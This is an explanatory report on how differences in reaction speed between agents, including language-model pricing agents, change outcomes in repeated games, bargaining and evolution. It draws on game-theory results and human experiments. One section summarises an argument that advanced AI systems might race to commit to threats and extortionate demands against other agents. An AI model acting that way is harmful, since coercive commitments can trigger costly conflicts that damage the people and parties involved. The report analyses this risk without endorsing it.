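# How differences in reaction speed between AI agents change strategic outcomes

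## What it means for one agent to react faster than another

In the study of strategic behaviour, reaction speed is how soon one party can respond to another's move. It matters wherever two parties deal with each other repeatedly, and pricing is the simplest example. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle online, and each uses an agent, a program that chooses and carries out actions on its owner's behalf, to set its price. One agent can change its price every 15 minutes, on the quarter-hour, and the other only on the hour.

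If the hourly agent cuts its price at noon, the 15-minute agent responds at 12:15, and the hourly agent cannot change its price again for another 45 minutes. The hourly agent's own response time depends on when the 15-minute agent changes its price. It takes 45 minutes to respond to a cut made at 12:15, but only 15 minutes to respond to one made at 12:45. If both agents change their prices at noon, the hourly agent cannot respond to the other's new price until one o'clock. Averaged over the four times each hour when the 15-minute agent can change its price, the hourly agent takes 37.5 minutes to respond, compared with 15 minutes for the 15-minute agent.

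An agent's *reaction lag* is the time between a rival's move and when the agent's reply takes effect. The agent with the shorter lag has a *speed advantage*. Real shops differ more in speed than the two kettle sellers do. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices from five large American online retailers. They found that two could reprice within the hour, one repriced daily, and two repriced weekly, early on Sunday morning.

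### Where the time goes

For stock exchanges, Hasbrouck and Saar (2013), in *Low-latency trading*, define latency as the time it takes to learn about an event, generate a response and have the exchange act on it. The same split works for any agent. Write $t_m$ for the moment of the rival's move, $t_o$ for the moment the agent observes it, $t_d$ for the moment it has decided, and $t_a$ for the moment its reply takes effect. Then

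$$\text{reaction lag} = \underbrace{(t_o - t_m)}_{\text{observing}} + \underbrace{(t_d - t_o)}_{\text{deciding}} + \underbrace{(t_a - t_d)}_{\text{acting}}.$$

How quickly an agent observes a change depends mostly on its access to data. A seller that downloads its rivals' prices once a night may not see a price change until most of a day later, however good its software. The two quickest retailers in Brown and MacKay's data could reprice within an hour, yet they took roughly 48 to 72 hours to respond to a slower rival's price change, perhaps because collecting and parsing other shops' prices takes time.

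Deciding is where an agent built on a large language model differs most from older pricing software, which only has to evaluate a formula. A language model produces its output in tokens, fragments of words that it generates one after another, and it often writes out a long stretch of reasoning before it settles on an action. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, therefore approximate decision time as

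$$T = N \times \tau,$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens the model generates and $\tau$ is the time it needs for each. (The formula leaves out the time the model takes to read its input, which is small when the output is long.) An agent that writes 2,000 tokens before it picks a price, at 50 tokens per second, takes 40 seconds.

The owner can shorten this by changing either term. Less reasoning lowers $N$. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran two open models as agents with their reasoning modes on, and reasoning made up between 29% and 68% of the output, depending on the model and the task. But cutting reasoning does not reliably save time. On a set of data-analysis tasks, one of the two models averaged 18 rounds of thinking and tool use with reasoning on and 109 with it off, largely because without reasoning it kept retrying failed file edits.

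Better serving hardware lowers $\tau$ without changing the model. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs the same model up to 2.5 times faster at a higher price per token. According to *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), the chip company Cerebras serves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, a rate at which the 2,000 tokens take under three seconds. So two agents with the same model and the same instructions can have very different lags because one owner pays more. The lag can also change from hour to hour. *JS$^2$* (2026), a study of scheduling agents' requests, finds that as more requests reach a server at once, waiting in the queue overtakes generating the answer as the main delay.

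Acting covers everything between the decision and its effect. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on video games that keep running while the models produce an answer, which takes between a quarter of a second and 19 seconds. The paper measures the time to an answer separately from action age, the time from observation to effect, because a finished answer may still have to wait until the game next accepts a move. The kettle sellers have the same problem, with longer waits. If an agent can change its price only on the hour, it gains nothing by deciding in three seconds instead of 40, unless the extra 37 seconds would have made it miss the slot.

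The model's share of the total time depends on what else the agent has to do. Yuan and colleagues found that the model accounted for 71% to 98% of running time, and tools, such as web search or running code, for the rest. But *JS$^2$* puts the model's share at only 60% to 72% in web-search tasks, and *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that other components dominated in five of ten applications. Tools can also take most of the time in everyday use. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers worked with coding agents, and tools took about 60% of the time the agents spent on a request. Calls longer than a minute made up only 4% of tool calls but 85% of tool time. An agent that reads rivals' web pages and then thinks about a price is probably closest to the web-search tasks, with the model taking most of its working time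 and the network taking a substantial remainder.

Waiting for a person can add more delay than all the other steps combined. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, the median wait for a developer's next message was 1.4 minutes, compared with about six seconds for a stretch of model output. Those waits were for new instructions rather than approvals, so they give only a sense of scale. Still, if a shop owner insists on confirming every price, the choice of model is probably irrelevant to the reaction lag.

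### Four kinds of speed

People who call an agent fast may mean that it replies sooner, moves more often, learns faster or commits earlier. An agent can do any of these without the others, and confusing them leads to mistakes in many arguments about speed.

The kettle example combines the first two, since its 15-minute agent both moves more often and replies sooner. An agent can also do one without the other. A seller that reprices every minute from day-old data moves often but replies late. In *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?*, Tadigotla (2026) treats the age of a firm's information about its rival and the interval between its own price changes as separate constraints, and sets each independently in a simulated market. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) distinguishes price changes made on a seller's own schedule from those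 triggered by a rival's move, as when software watches a competitor's website and reprices as soon as something changes there. A seller that relies only on triggers might change its price twice a month and still answer every move within seconds.

Learning speed is how much experience an agent needs before its behaviour changes. A pricing program may respond to each rival price within a second but take months to learn that its way of responding loses money. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026), a firm chooses, for strategic reasons, how slowly its program moves towards the price it will eventually settle on. Pan and colleagues assign learning and replying to separate models. A slow, capable model analyses a fast model's failures between games and writes instructions for it, and the fast model then plays alone. The fast model can therefore improve from one game to the next without having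 to wait for the slow one during play.

Commitment means being bound to an action or to a rule for responding, so that others must treat it as fixed. A seller that announces a price at 9:00 but can withdraw it at 9:01 has moved first without committing. Software can commit a firm because firms usually rewrite a pricing program less often than the program changes prices. Brown and MacKay argue that the firm is bound by its rule between rewrites, whereas a human manager could reconsider at every step. Their later paper, *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, models faster pricing and commitment over several periods separately. Slowness can also create commitment, because the hourly agent cannot withdraw its noon price before one o'clock.

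### Faster than whom

Suppose both kettle sellers buy better systems and become 60 times faster, so that one reprices every 15 seconds and the other every minute. The faster agent's response to its rival's move is still in force for three quarters of each cycle, so the strategic position has hardly changed. In a race for a single prize, such as a share on offer at an outdated price, only the order of arrival matters, so a lead of a microsecond is worth as much as a lead of a minute.

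*The Cost of Latency in High-Frequency Trading* (Moallemi and Sağlam, 2013) gives three reasons why a trader may care about delay. A slow trader acts on stale information, loses opportunities to faster competitors, and joins the queue later on exchanges that fill orders at the same price in order of arrival. The last two depend on the trader's delay relative to other traders. *Risk and return in high-frequency trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues) finds that such relative differences account for much of the gap in performance between trading firms.

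Stale information is the exception, because it hurts an agent even when no rival is faster. If a supplier raises the wholesale price of kettles, a seller that notices a day late loses money on every sale in between. Pan and colleagues give an example from the game Snake in which turning left was safe when the model read the board. The model took 824 milliseconds to answer and the game advanced every 667, so the snake had already moved and the turn killed it. An agent's absolute lag matters when the world changes by itself, but its lag relative to a rival's matters more when the important change is the rival's next move, which is the usual case in the rest of this report.

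### Repeated games and the prisoner's dilemma

A *repeated game* is the same interaction played many times, so players can reward or punish earlier moves. A *leader* moves first, and a *follower* chooses after observing the leader's move. *Deterrence* means keeping a rival from making a move by leading it to expect that it would lose more from the reply than it gains from the move. The benchmark for pricing is the *competitive price*, which sellers reach when they all set prices at the same time and each maximises its own immediate profit. Economists call it the Bertrand-Nash price.

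The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of the temptation to break a profitable truce. Each kettle seller either keeps a high price or cuts it. Each cell lists the profit of the seller whose choice labels the row, then the rival's profit.

| | Rival keeps the high price | Rival cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the high price** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Cut** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A seller earns more by cutting its price, whatever the rival does. If the rival holds the high price, cutting earns 5 instead of 3, and if the rival cuts, it earns 1 instead of 0. If the sellers meet only once, both cut and each earns 1, although each would have earned 3 if both had held the high price. Game theorists call holding "cooperating" and cutting "defecting". The terms describe the choices from the sellers' point of view, since kettle buyers benefit when prices are cut.

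Reaction lag matters once the game is repeated. Suppose the table shows profit per quarter-hour and both prices start high. If the hourly agent cuts its price at noon, it earns 5 in the first quarter-hour. Its rival then cuts too, and the hourly agent earns 1 in each of the remaining three. Its total for the hour is 8, compared with 12 if it had kept its price high. If the 15-minute agent instead cuts at 12:15, it earns 5 in each of the three quarter-hours before the hourly agent can respond, for a total of 15 instead of 9. The hourly agent can punish the cut from one o'clock onwards, so whether the cut pays in the end depends on how long the punishment lasts and how much weight the 15-minute agent gives to later profit.

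A short lag lets an agent punish a rival almost at once and enjoy its own defections for longer, but it can also be a disadvantage, because the rival knows that the quick agent can adapt. In the prisoner's dilemma this does no harm, because the best answer to a cut is another cut, so adapting and punishing are the same. In many other dealings, the best answer to a rival who will not budge is to give way. Suppose a supplier's agent sends a final offer and then goes offline until after the offer expires. The buyer's agent can reply in seconds, but a counter-offer would reach nobody, so it should accept if a poor deal is better than none. The supplier's slowness effectively commits it to the offer. The hourly kettle seller can try something similar at noon by choosing the price that will draw the most favourable response from a rival that is sure to respond. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a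 critical review of the research on pricing programs, notes that a firm may even have an incentive to stay slow for this reason.

A fast agent can threaten to respond immediately, but when the time comes it can just as quickly do whatever suits it best. If that means giving way, a rival that expects this has a reason to challenge it. This problem motivates most of the work on reaction speed.

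## When moving first pays and when replying last pays

Replying last is an advantage in games where the best reply hurts the player who moved first. When the best reply is to give way, moving first is better.

### Matching pennies, Chicken and a choice of quantities

In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin. One wins if the faces match, and the other wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. If they play at the same moment, neither can do better than pick a face at random, and each wins half the time. If one player sees the other's coin before choosing, that player wins every round.

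In matching pennies, one side's gain is always the other's loss. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, point out that in games of this sort following is never worse than leading. Write $u(a,b)$ for player A's payoff when A chooses $a$ and B chooses $b$. Then

$$\max_a \min_b u(a,b) \;\le\; \min_b \max_a u(a,b).$$

The left side is what A gets by choosing first, when B picks the reply that is worst for A. The right side is what A gets when B has to choose first. In matching pennies, the two values are 0 and 1. The two sides are equal only if the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player would want to change alone. In that case, the order of play makes no difference.

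The follower has an advantage only if it sees which side of the coin is up. If the first mover tosses the coin and reveals the odds but not the result, the first mover still wins half the time. So a slow player in a contest like this can protect itself by being unpredictable, as long as its move stays hidden until the other player has moved.

In the game of Chicken, by contrast, moving first is an advantage. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In each cell of the table, the first number is the payoff to the driver choosing the row, and the second is the other driver's payoff.

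| | Rival swerves | Rival goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Go straight** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel gets 4. The other driver can then only swerve and get 2 or crash and get 0, so they swerve. Quick reflexes don't help the other driver, because they let the first driver count on a swerve. But throwing out the wheel works only if the other driver sees it in time. If both drivers do it at the same moment, they crash and both get 0.

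Competition over quantities is a milder case. Two firms sell the same good at zero cost, and each decides how much to produce. The price is $1 - q_1 - q_2$, so firm 1 earns $q_1(1 - q_1 - q_2)$, and its best reply to its rival's output is $q_1 = (1 - q_2)/2$. If the firms choose simultaneously, each produces 1/3, the price is 1/3 and each earns 1/9. If firm 1 leads, it can count on firm 2 to produce $(1 - q_1)/2$, so it maximises

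$$q_1\left(1 - q_1 - \frac{1 - q_1}{2}\right) = \frac{q_1(1 - q_1)}{2}.$$

Firm 1, the leader, does best by choosing $q_1 = 1/2$. Firm 2, the follower, then produces 1/4, and the price falls to 1/4, so the leader earns 1/8 and the follower earns 1/16. The follower would earn more if it could not observe the leader's output, because the leader would then have no reason to produce so much. Economists call a game with this order of play a Stackelberg game.

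The leader's profit depends on its being unable to revise. Once firm 2 has settled on 1/4, firm 1 would rather cut back to 3/8, which would raise its profit from 1/8 to 9/64. A rival that expects the cut has no reason to hold its own output down to 1/4, and if both firms keep adjusting they end up back at 1/3 each. So a firm that can change its output quickly cannot lead, however early it announces a figure. (When similar firms compete on price instead, the follower does better than the leader.)

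### Being out of reach

The driver without a steering wheel gains by giving up an option. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) builds a theory of bargaining on this paradox. Suppose a house is worth 20,000 dollars to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer can say that he will pay no more than 16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. Suppose instead that the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third person, agreeing to forfeit 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000. Paying even 17,000 would then cost him 22,000 in all, so the seller has to accept 16,000 or lose the sale. The bet can still fail, since the seller can look for the third person and offer a small sum to call it off.

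If both sides can make binding offers and each hears the other's immediately, the side that offers first wins. Schelling then considers bargaining by letter, where an offer binds its writer when signed but the other side learns of it only when it arrives. If two letters cross and their demands are incompatible, there is no sale. The advantage may go to a party who cannot receive messages, provided the other side knows this. Since a letter cannot deter that party from making its own offer, only the other side's restraint can prevent a stalemate.

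*Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, an essay on Schelling's book, retells a case in which two parachutists land far apart in the mountains and have to meet. One deliberately breaks his radio so that it can transmit but not receive. He gives his position and sits down, and the other spends two days climbing rocks and crossing streams to reach him.

An agent with a long reaction lag can't be reached between its moves, just as the supplier's agent couldn't be reached once it went offline. This helps the agent only if its rival knows about it and has time to adapt before the chance of a deal passes. Schelling warns that someone who wrongly believes the other side can receive a threat may make it, see no response, and then have to carry it out at a cost to both sides. He therefore thinks soldiers facing a riot should behave so impassively that the crowd can see no message is reaching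 them. If neither side can be reached, they face the same problem as two parties whose letters cross.

A quick agent can get the same benefit without slowing down if it can bind its reply in advance. Schelling works through a game in which two players do best by making the same choice. If both choose left, the first mover gets 5 and the second mover 2. If both choose right, the first mover gets 2 and the second mover 5. If they fail to match, neither gets more than 1. A second mover who is free to choose will match whatever it sees, so the first mover picks left and the second mover gets 2. Now suppose the second mover has visibly arranged beforehand to lose 5 whenever it picks left. It will then pick right whatever the first mover does, so the first mover picks right too, and the second mover gets 5 without incurring the penalty. Schelling describes commitment in general as visibly and irreversibly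 reducing some of one's own payoffs. Pricing software that replies within seconds, but that its owner rarely rewrites, may have the advantages of both speed and commitment.

### When the slower learner leads

So far we have assumed that each player knows the other's best reply. Often the players have to learn it, and then how often each one updates can determine who leads. Zrnic and colleagues study this in strategic classification, where a decision-maker scores people who adjust their behavior in response. For example, a bank bases its lending on credit scores, and applicants open extra credit cards to raise theirs. Earlier researchers had assumed that the bank leads by publishing its rule and that applicants follow.

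Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn. In each round the slower side updates once, and then the faster side updates $\tau$ times. If $\tau$ is large, the faster side has nearly reached its best reply before the slower side moves again. The slower side's results therefore depend on that reply, and over many rounds it learns to take the reply into account when it chooses, which makes it the leader. A spam filter that stays in place for months leads, because spammers can tailor their emails to it. If the filter retrains every couple of hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, and they care about how many emails the retrained filter will let through. Zrnic and colleagues also cite ride-hailing drivers who log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to respond to the apparent shortage by raising fares, and then log back on.

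It can be better for both sides if the applicants lead. In a linear regression example, applicants can shift their features by any amount $m$ up to a budget $B$. The more they shift, the less weight a quickly retrained model puts on the features. With the true effect of the features set to 1, the weight falls to $1/(1+m^2)$, so applicants raise their average score by

$$\frac{m}{1+m^2},$$

which is largest at $m = 1$. Applicants who lead therefore stop at 1, even if they could go further. If the bank leads, its model is already fixed when they react, so they use their whole budget, and the bank allows for that by trusting the features less from the start. With $B = 2$, applicants gain 0.5 if they lead and 0.4 if the bank does. The bank's loss, beyond what random noise makes unavoidable, is 0.25 if the applicants lead and 0.4 if it leads itself. If the budget is 1 or less, the order makes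 no difference.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The proofs let the gap in update rates grow without limit, and they assume that each side has a single best reply. They also assume that the players are no-regret learners, which means that over time they do about as well, on average, as the best single choice would have done. In the simulations, the faster side made 100 or 200 updates for each one by the slower side, over 50,000 rounds. Being slower makes a side the leader, but it gains from leading only if it works out how the other side reacts. Spammers who kept writing emails to beat last week's filter would not get that gain.

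### The Red King effect

Natural selection can produce a similar result with no foresight on either side. Biologists often expect the faster-evolving of two species to win, as when a parasite adapts before its host can develop immunity, which they call the Red Queen effect. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) studied how two species that benefit each other divide the gains. They found that the slower-evolving species is likely to take the larger share, because it cannot change its behavior quickly and is therefore committed to its threats.

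*Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013) restates the model. Each species contains "generous" and "selfish" types, named for how much they contribute. A selfish individual with a generous partner gets 2, and the partner gets 1. Two generous partners get 1.5 each, and two selfish ones get nothing. These payoffs are half those in the Chicken game above, with selfishness corresponding to going straight. A selfish individual does better than a generous one when more than two thirds of the other species is generous, and worse when less than two thirds is.

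Suppose both species start below two thirds. Generosity pays in both, and the faster species becomes generous first. Once it has passed two thirds, selfishness pays in the slower species, which ends up entirely selfish. If both start above two thirds, the race goes the other way: the faster species turns selfish first and the slower one has to be generous. The slower species comes out ahead overall because the lower region contains 4/9 of all possible starting points and the upper one only 1/9. (In the remaining 4/9, one species starts above the threshold and the other below, and each wins half of these whatever the speeds.)

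In general, if the threshold is $x^*$ and one species evolves very much faster, the slower species wins from a share

$$(x^*)^2 + x^*(1 - x^*) = x^*$$

of the starting points. With two partners this is two thirds. The slower species therefore has the advantage when the threshold is above one half and loses it when the threshold is below. Gokhale and Traulsen show how easily that can happen. When 20 individuals take part in each interaction and one generous individual is enough to produce the benefit, the threshold drops to 0.063. Selfishness then pays almost everywhere, so the species that turns selfish sooner nearly always wins.

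The advantage also depends on the payoff from mutual generosity. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) uses $k$ for this payoff instead of 1.5, which makes the threshold $1/(3-k)$. The slower species has the advantage if $k$ is above 1, that is, if each side does better when both give way than when it gives way alone. The faster species has the advantage if $k$ is below 1. In *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015), which models a game with several partners, adding a large enough reward for cooperating moves the advantage from the faster species to the slower one.

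These results all describe where evolution first settles. Veller and colleagues also follow finite populations over much longer periods, in which rare mutations occasionally shift them from one arrangement to the other. Many of the short-run results then disappear or reverse. Generation time, perhaps the nearest biological counterpart to how often an agent updates, has no long-run effect on which partner does better. But in a game with the payoffs of matching pennies, they find that faster evolution helps in the long run, whatever makes a species evolve faster.

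### Commitment races

If the first player to bind itself wins Chicken, every player has a reason to bind itself early, perhaps before thinking it through. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that advanced AI systems could commit too early for this reason. The argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences and give no weight to how their options came about. Such an agent threatens others whenever it expects them to give in without retaliating, and it gives in to credible threats unless its reputation matters more. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. Each wants to make its own commitments before it has to take anyone else's into account.

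Which agent moves first depends on who learns of whose commitment before making its own, not on clock time. Suppose one agent commits on Monday and another, unaware of this, commits on Tuesday. Neither has moved first in this sense. But if the second agent had studied the first one's program on Sunday and worked out what it was going to do, the second would have been the follower before either had committed. Observing quickly can therefore be a handicap, since an agent that learns about its rivals sooner has more commitments to give way to. An agent can avoid this by committing before it learns about its rivals, but it is then more likely to choose badly.

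In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying but define it by different rules of fair division. The Nash bargaining solution picks the division that maximises the product of the two gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose there are 10 units to divide and one side can use at most 5. The Nash solution gives 5 to each, while Kalai-Smorodinsky gives about 6.67 to the side that could use all 10 and 3.33 to the other. If each side has bound itself to the rule that favours it, their demands total 11.67 units, and they will fight over what each sincerely regards as bullying.

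Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents who see this coming may not wait, because each gains individually from not waiting, though all would gain if they all waited. Such fights are rare among people, but that is not very reassuring, because people can seldom bind themselves at will, whereas a program can alter its own code. As a toddler, for example, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and luckily she couldn't commit to it. The argument is theoretical, with no experiment behind it, and Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is a big one.

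The most direct reply is to refuse to reward commitments that others make to extort. If everyone knows an agent ignores such commitments, nobody gains by making them. The agent can also refuse only some of the time. Suppose it regards 5 out of 10 as fair and its rival insists on 6. If the agent accepts with a probability just under 5/6, the rival can expect slightly less than 5, so it would have done better to ask for a fair share. For a demand of 9, the probability drops to just under 5/9. In the example above, the agent would accept the demand for 6.67 about three times in four, so the deal would fail about a quarter of the time instead of always.

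This policy limits the damage from honest disagreement about fairness, which makes it more attractive than flat refusal. But it deters only rivals that learn of it before they commit. An agent that committed earlier will keep making its demand, and it may have committed early so that no such policy could influence it.

Another way to respond to an opponent who might commit first is to avoid seeing the commitment. In a game of chicken, a blindfolded driver cannot react when the other driver throws out the steering wheel, so throwing it out gains nothing. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an artificial superintelligence should not simulate the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and fell back on a weaker claim, that the scheme could keep a small overlap between two demands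 from escalating into disaster. Two blindfolded drivers can also still crash if each guesses that the other will swerve. A more cautious agent might commit only to a procedure, such as applying whatever rule of fairness both sides can agree on once they meet, but it would still have to decide in advance which procedures it was willing to accept.

### Who gains in each game

| Game | Who gains | Condition |
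|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | The follower, 1 against 0 | It sees the actual move and not just the odds |
| Chicken | The leader, 4 against 2 | The rival sees the commitment in time and has made none itself |
| Quantity competition | The leader, 1/8 against 1/16 | It cannot revise its output |
| Price competition | The follower | The firms are alike and their products similar but not identical |
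| Scoring applicants by linear regression | Both sides, if the applicants lead | Applicants can shift their features by more than 1 |
| Two species that benefit each other | The slower-evolving species, in the short run | Selfishness pays only when more than half of the other species is generous |

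## How fast retaliation deters defection

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, quick enough retaliation makes defecting unprofitable. How quick it has to be depends on the payoffs and on how much the defector values future payoffs.

### The longest lag that still deters

Suppose two agents deal with each other continuously. Each earns $R$ per second while both cooperate and $P$ per second while both defect. An agent that defects while the other cooperates earns $T$ per second, where $T > R > P$. Each agent discounts later profit at a rate $r$, so a unit of profit $t$ seconds from now counts as $e^{-rt}$. Both agents play grim trigger, which means that an agent defects forever once it sees the other defect.

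Cooperating forever is worth $R/r$. An agent that defects earns $T$ until the reply takes effect, after a lag $L$, and $P$ from then on, which is worth

$$\int_0^L T e^{-rt}\,dt + \int_L^\infty P e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{T - (T-P)e^{-rL}}{r}.$$

Defecting does not pay if this is no more than $R/r$, which means

$$e^{-rL} \;\ge\; \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

The left side is the weight the agent gives to profit at the moment its punishment starts. With the kettle sellers' payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right side is 1/2, so $L$ can be at most $\ln 2 / r$. If $r$ is 0.01 per second, the punishment has to start within about 69 seconds.

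No firm discounts money that steeply. At an ordinary rate of 10% a year, with the same payoffs, a reply could come almost seven years late and still deter defection. But $r$ is also high when the relationship may soon end. If there is a constant 1% chance per second that the other side leaves, even a perfectly patient agent should use a rate of 0.01 per second, because it can expect only another 100 seconds of profit. So a lag of a minute or two matters between agents that meet briefly, while shops that expect to compete for years can deter each other with price cuts that come days late.

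Grim trigger is drastic, and a quick agent can manage with much less. Suppose both sides go back to cooperating after a punishment of $D$ seconds. With the same payoffs, defecting does not pay if

$$e^{-rD} \le 2 - e^{rL}.$$

At $r = 0.01$, an agent that replies in 2 seconds needs to punish for slightly more than 2 seconds, while one that takes a minute to reply needs to punish for nearly three minutes.

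### Facing a faster rival

An agent's incentive to defect depends on how quickly its rival can retaliate, not on its own speed. Suppose one agent replies in 2 seconds and the other in 10 minutes, with the same payoffs, the same rate of 0.01 per second and both playing grim trigger. If the slow agent defects, it earns 5 per second for only 2 seconds, so defecting is worth 108, compared with 300 for cooperating. If the fast agent defects, the dealings will almost certainly end before the slow one can reply, so defecting is worth 499 and only the fast agent gains by it.

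This can leave both agents worse off. A slow agent that anticipates the problem will defect from the start, and each side then gets 100 instead of 300. Making the fast agent faster would not help, because the obstacle is the slow agent's lag. Cutting that lag from ten minutes to one would bring it under the 69-second limit, and both agents would gain equally. The fast agent could also bind itself to give ten minutes' notice of any change, so that the slow agent's reply took effect at the same moment as the change. Deterrence is also easier if the two expect to deal with each other for longer. At a rate of 0.001 per second, which corresponds to dealings of about 17 minutes on average, the limit rises to 693 seconds and the ten-minute agent can deter defection.

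An agent that moves on a fixed schedule deters defection less than its average lag suggests, because a rival can defect when the wait for a reply will be longest. The hourly kettle seller's rival, for example, can do this by cutting its price at noon.

In a larger group, a quick observer can partly make up for a slow one. *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (Kinateder, 2009) analyzes a three-player dilemma played in rounds. Each player earns 3 per round if all cooperate. A defector earns 4 while the other two cooperate, 2 when one of them also defects, and 1 when all three defect. If both of the others see a defection immediately, defecting does not benefit a player who values the next round at least a third as much as the current one. If one of them sees it a round late, the defector earns 2 for one round before dropping to 1, and the threshold rises from 1/3 to 0.414. However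 late that player is, the threshold never exceeds 1/2, provided the other sees the defection immediately.

### Experiments with people

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested whether people cooperate more when they can respond sooner. They paired students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, for 60-second games, with a new partner each time. Students earned 10 points each if both cooperated and 4 or 8 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 14 or 18 and the other student got nothing. In the continuous version, students could switch whenever they liked, and each saw the other's switch within 50 milliseconds. Another version divided the minute into eight subperiods, and students learned their partner's choice only at the end of each. In a third, they made a single choice for the whole minute.

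After the students had played 12 games, the median rate of mutual cooperation was 89% in continuous time, 25% with eight subperiods and zero with a single choice. Changing the payoffs made little difference in continuous time, where the median ranged from 81% to 93%, but with eight subperiods it ranged from zero to 75%.

The students' behaviour within each minute fits the reasoning behind the lag condition, though they were more forgiving than grim trigger. When one student defected, the other followed after a median of 0.62 seconds. If the defection came before the last ten seconds, the defector was usually the first to cooperate again, and the pair returned to mutual cooperation in 85% of cases. Most pairs then cooperated until the last few seconds.

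That they cooperated at all is surprising, because everyone knew when the game would end. Nobody can punish a defection in the final moment, so both players should defect then. But if both are going to defect at the end anyway, there is nothing to lose by defecting slightly earlier, and the argument repeats all the way back to the start. Friedman and Oprea explain why fast replies weaken this chain. Let $\tau$ be the reaction lag as a fraction of the game, $x$ the lone defector's payoff and $y$ the payoff when both defect. A player who simply cooperates until the other defects loses at most

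$$(x + y - 10)\,\tau$$

compared with a player who guesses the other's timing perfectly. With $x = 18$ and $y = 4$, that is 0.12 points if the lag is 1% of the game, and 1.5 points if it is one eighth. Cooperating throughout earns 10, so at the shorter lag there is hardly any reason to try to defect first.

If players don't bother about losses of this size, one plausible pattern of play gives a median cooperation rate of

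$$c = 1 - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,x}{10-y}\,\tau.$$

For the same payoffs, the formula predicts 96% cooperation at a lag of 1% of the game and 47% at a lag of one eighth. The students' actual rates were 89% and 50%. The formula also implies that cooperation should disappear once the lag reaches about 24% of the game. In new sessions, Friedman and Oprea varied the number of subperiods from 2 to 60. Cooperation never became established with 2 or 4 subperiods. It then rose almost linearly as the lag fell, and came close to the continuous level with one-second subperiods. These results are good evidence for the formula because they tested it at lags the first experiment had not covered. However, the formula assumes that both players have the same lag, and other patterns of play are also consistent with the theory.

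Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015), in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, studied what happens when players don't know when the game will end. They had 240 people, mostly students at the University of Bologna, play games that lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds, or ended at random after an average of 20 or 60 seconds. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting six or seven times a second. The study compared median cooperation rates across the four kinds of game.

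| | Known end | Random end |
|---|---|---|
| **60 seconds** | 84% | 85% |
| **20 seconds** | 79% | 47% |

Many players in the short games with a random end did not sustain cooperation, although the lag condition suggests they easily could have. The payoffs were 2 for a lone defector, 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, so the right side of the condition is again 1/2. A random end after 20 seconds on average corresponds to a rate of 0.05 per second, which allows a lag of almost 14 seconds. Cooperators who met a defector stopped cooperating after about 1.6 seconds, well within that limit.

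Bigoni and colleagues argue that this happens because players have to learn that cooperation pays, even when a short reaction lag makes it possible. Some games with a random end last only a few seconds, and players do better in those by defecting from the start. They calculate that a player who always defected against a willing cooperator would earn an average of 0.48 per second in the short random games, compared with 0.14 in short games with a known end. Two cooperators would earn 1 each in either case, but this advantage is harder to learn when defection often does fairly well. In an additional treatment, players faced the same mixture of lengths but knew each one in advance. Mean cooperation was 57%, between the 52% of the random games and the 63% of the fixed 20-second ones.

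Players defected later as they gained experience. In the 60-second games with a known end, cooperation broke down about 18 seconds before the end in the first six games and 7 seconds before it in the last five. In experiments with slower, separate rounds, players typically learn to defect sooner.

Even in continuous time, people need about half a second to react. Calford and Oprea (2017), in *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, removed this lag by freezing the game clock whenever one player moved until the other had decided how to respond. They used a market-entry game instead of a prisoner's dilemma. Both players earned more by waiting, but the first to enter got a bonus and the second paid a penalty, so each was tempted to enter first.

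When the clock was frozen to remove the reaction lag, nearly everyone entered about 40% of the way through the game. Calford's *Continuous vs. Discrete Time* explains that this is the best equilibrium for the two players together. When the half-second lag was restored, the median player entered immediately in a 10-second game, 20% of the way through a 60-second game and 30% of the way through a 280-second game. Under the usual equilibrium theory, any lag should lead both players to enter immediately. The median player did so only in the shortest game, where the lag made up about 5% of the time. In the longest game, where it made up about 0.2%, entry stayed much closer to the 40% point.

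These experiments are strong evidence that people cooperate more when everyone can respond quickly. But they all varied both players' speed together, so they did not test the theoretical prediction that a fast player will defect because its rival is slow.

### When a quick reply is a mistake

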